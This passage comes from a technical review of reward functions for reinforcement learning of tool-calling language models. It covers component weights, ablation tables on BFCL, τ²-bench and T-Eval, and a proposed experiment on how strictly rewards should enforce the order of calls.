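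Their reward has five components, with weights of 0.5 for valid calls, 0.5 for coverage, 0.2 for correct tool names, 0.1 for correct parameter values and 0.15 for efficiency. The efficiency component is there because coverage alone never penalises extra calls, and each extra call is another chance to match a reference step. With n reference calls, the agent can make up to n + ⌈n/2⌉ calls without penalty. The limit for the shopping task is six, so looking at the cart twice before N P A O is not penalised. Eight calls would give an efficiency score of −0.5 × (8 − 6)/6 ≈ −0.17 before weighting.

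Abdelaziz and colleagues removed or changed individual components when training Qwen3-4B. These are the results on BFCL's multi-turn tasks, τ²-bench and T-Eval, another benchmark of tool use:

| Training | BFCL multi-turn | τ²-bench | T-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 25.0 | 76.7 |
| Full reward | 29.0 | 28.6 | 78.2 |
| No coverage | 26.6 | 29.0 | 76.7 |
| No tool-name component | 23.0 | 27.8 | 75.8 |
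| No efficiency penalty | 25.0 | 28.5 | 76.5 |
| Penalty from the first extra call | 22.4 | 25.5 | 78.6 |

Removing coverage lowered the BFCL score by 2.4 points and slightly improved the result on τ²-bench. Coverage as a whole had a modest effect, and the order condition is only part of it. Penalising every extra call hurt results on the first two benchmarks more than having no efficiency penalty did. For these tasks, tolerating harmless extra steps may matter at least as much as tolerating reordering.

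### An experiment that would isolate order

According to Liu and colleagues, recent tool-learning rewards differ in how they grade correctness, which extra objectives they add, and whether they shape the reward or the advantage. The treatment of free pairs cuts across all of these. To isolate it, an experimenter could train the same model on the same tasks with the coverage formula above and change only the list of prerequisites. One version would use the true dependencies, another would require every pair of steps to follow the reference order, and a third would have no prerequisites:

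| Trajectory | Every pair in reference order | True dependencies | No prerequisites |
|---|---|---|---|
| N P A O | 4/4 | 4/4 | 4/4 |
| P A N O | 2/4 | 4/4 | 4/4 |
| N O P A | 3/4 | 3/4 | 4/4 |

Call matching, partial credit, and the other components and their weights would stay the same. Comparing the first two versions would show the effect of penalising valid reorderings, and comparing the last two would show the effect of ignoring real constraints. ORCA's robot experiments suggest that ignoring them can do a lot of harm on fixed sequences.

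The number of valid orders should vary while the number of calls stays fixed. With five calls, for example, the experimenter could use these structures:

- **One order:** all five calls form a chain.
- **Two orders:** the second and third calls can swap.
- **Six orders:** the three middle calls can come in any order.
- **24 orders:** the first four calls can come in any order before the last.

If penalised reorderings are the problem, the first two versions should perform equally on chains and diverge as the number of orders grows. A gap that was just as large on chains would suggest another cause. Grading tasks by depth, as DepthBench does, can't distinguish between these possibilities, because longer tasks are also harder to complete in a single fixed order.

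A model can avoid the penalty by learning a consistent order, so the experimenter should also compare references that use a consistent order with references that order free steps at random. The experimenter should judge success by the final state and any required lookups, not by resemblance to a reference, and should run each version several times. Distinguishing 80% from 85% success takes about 900 test tasks per version, assuming independent samples, an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and the usual 5% significance level.

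The closest existing comparison for tool calls comes from Choi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *MENTOR*. They train small models on mathematics problems, using trajectories from a much larger model as references. Their reward has one component for the correct answer, one for calls that run without errors, and one for using the same set of tools as the larger model, in any order. They also replaced the set comparison with a stricter match adapted from *ToolRL*, keeping the other two components:

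| Reward for Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | BFCL | Questions requiring retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and valid calls | 26.71 | 30.58 | 8.61 |
| The same, plus strict match | 26.82 | 30.47 | 18.19 |
| The same, plus set match | 27.95 | 31.52 | 21.08 |

Set match did better on all three, by 1.1, 1.1 and 2.9 points. Choi and colleagues describe the strict version as sequential matching, but *ToolRL*'s reward also compares parameters, which set match ignores. The small model could therefore have improved because set match relaxes requirements other than order. The BFCL difference is also uncertain, because their main results give 33.52 for the same set-match method, two points higher than in this comparison. In those results, its lead over strict matching without the valid-call component is only 0.4 points.

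Two experiments described earlier come less close. Every RC-GRPO run used the same order-insensitive reward. The CraftWorld agents had rewards that differed in which orders they allowed, but they were learning a small game rather than tool calls.
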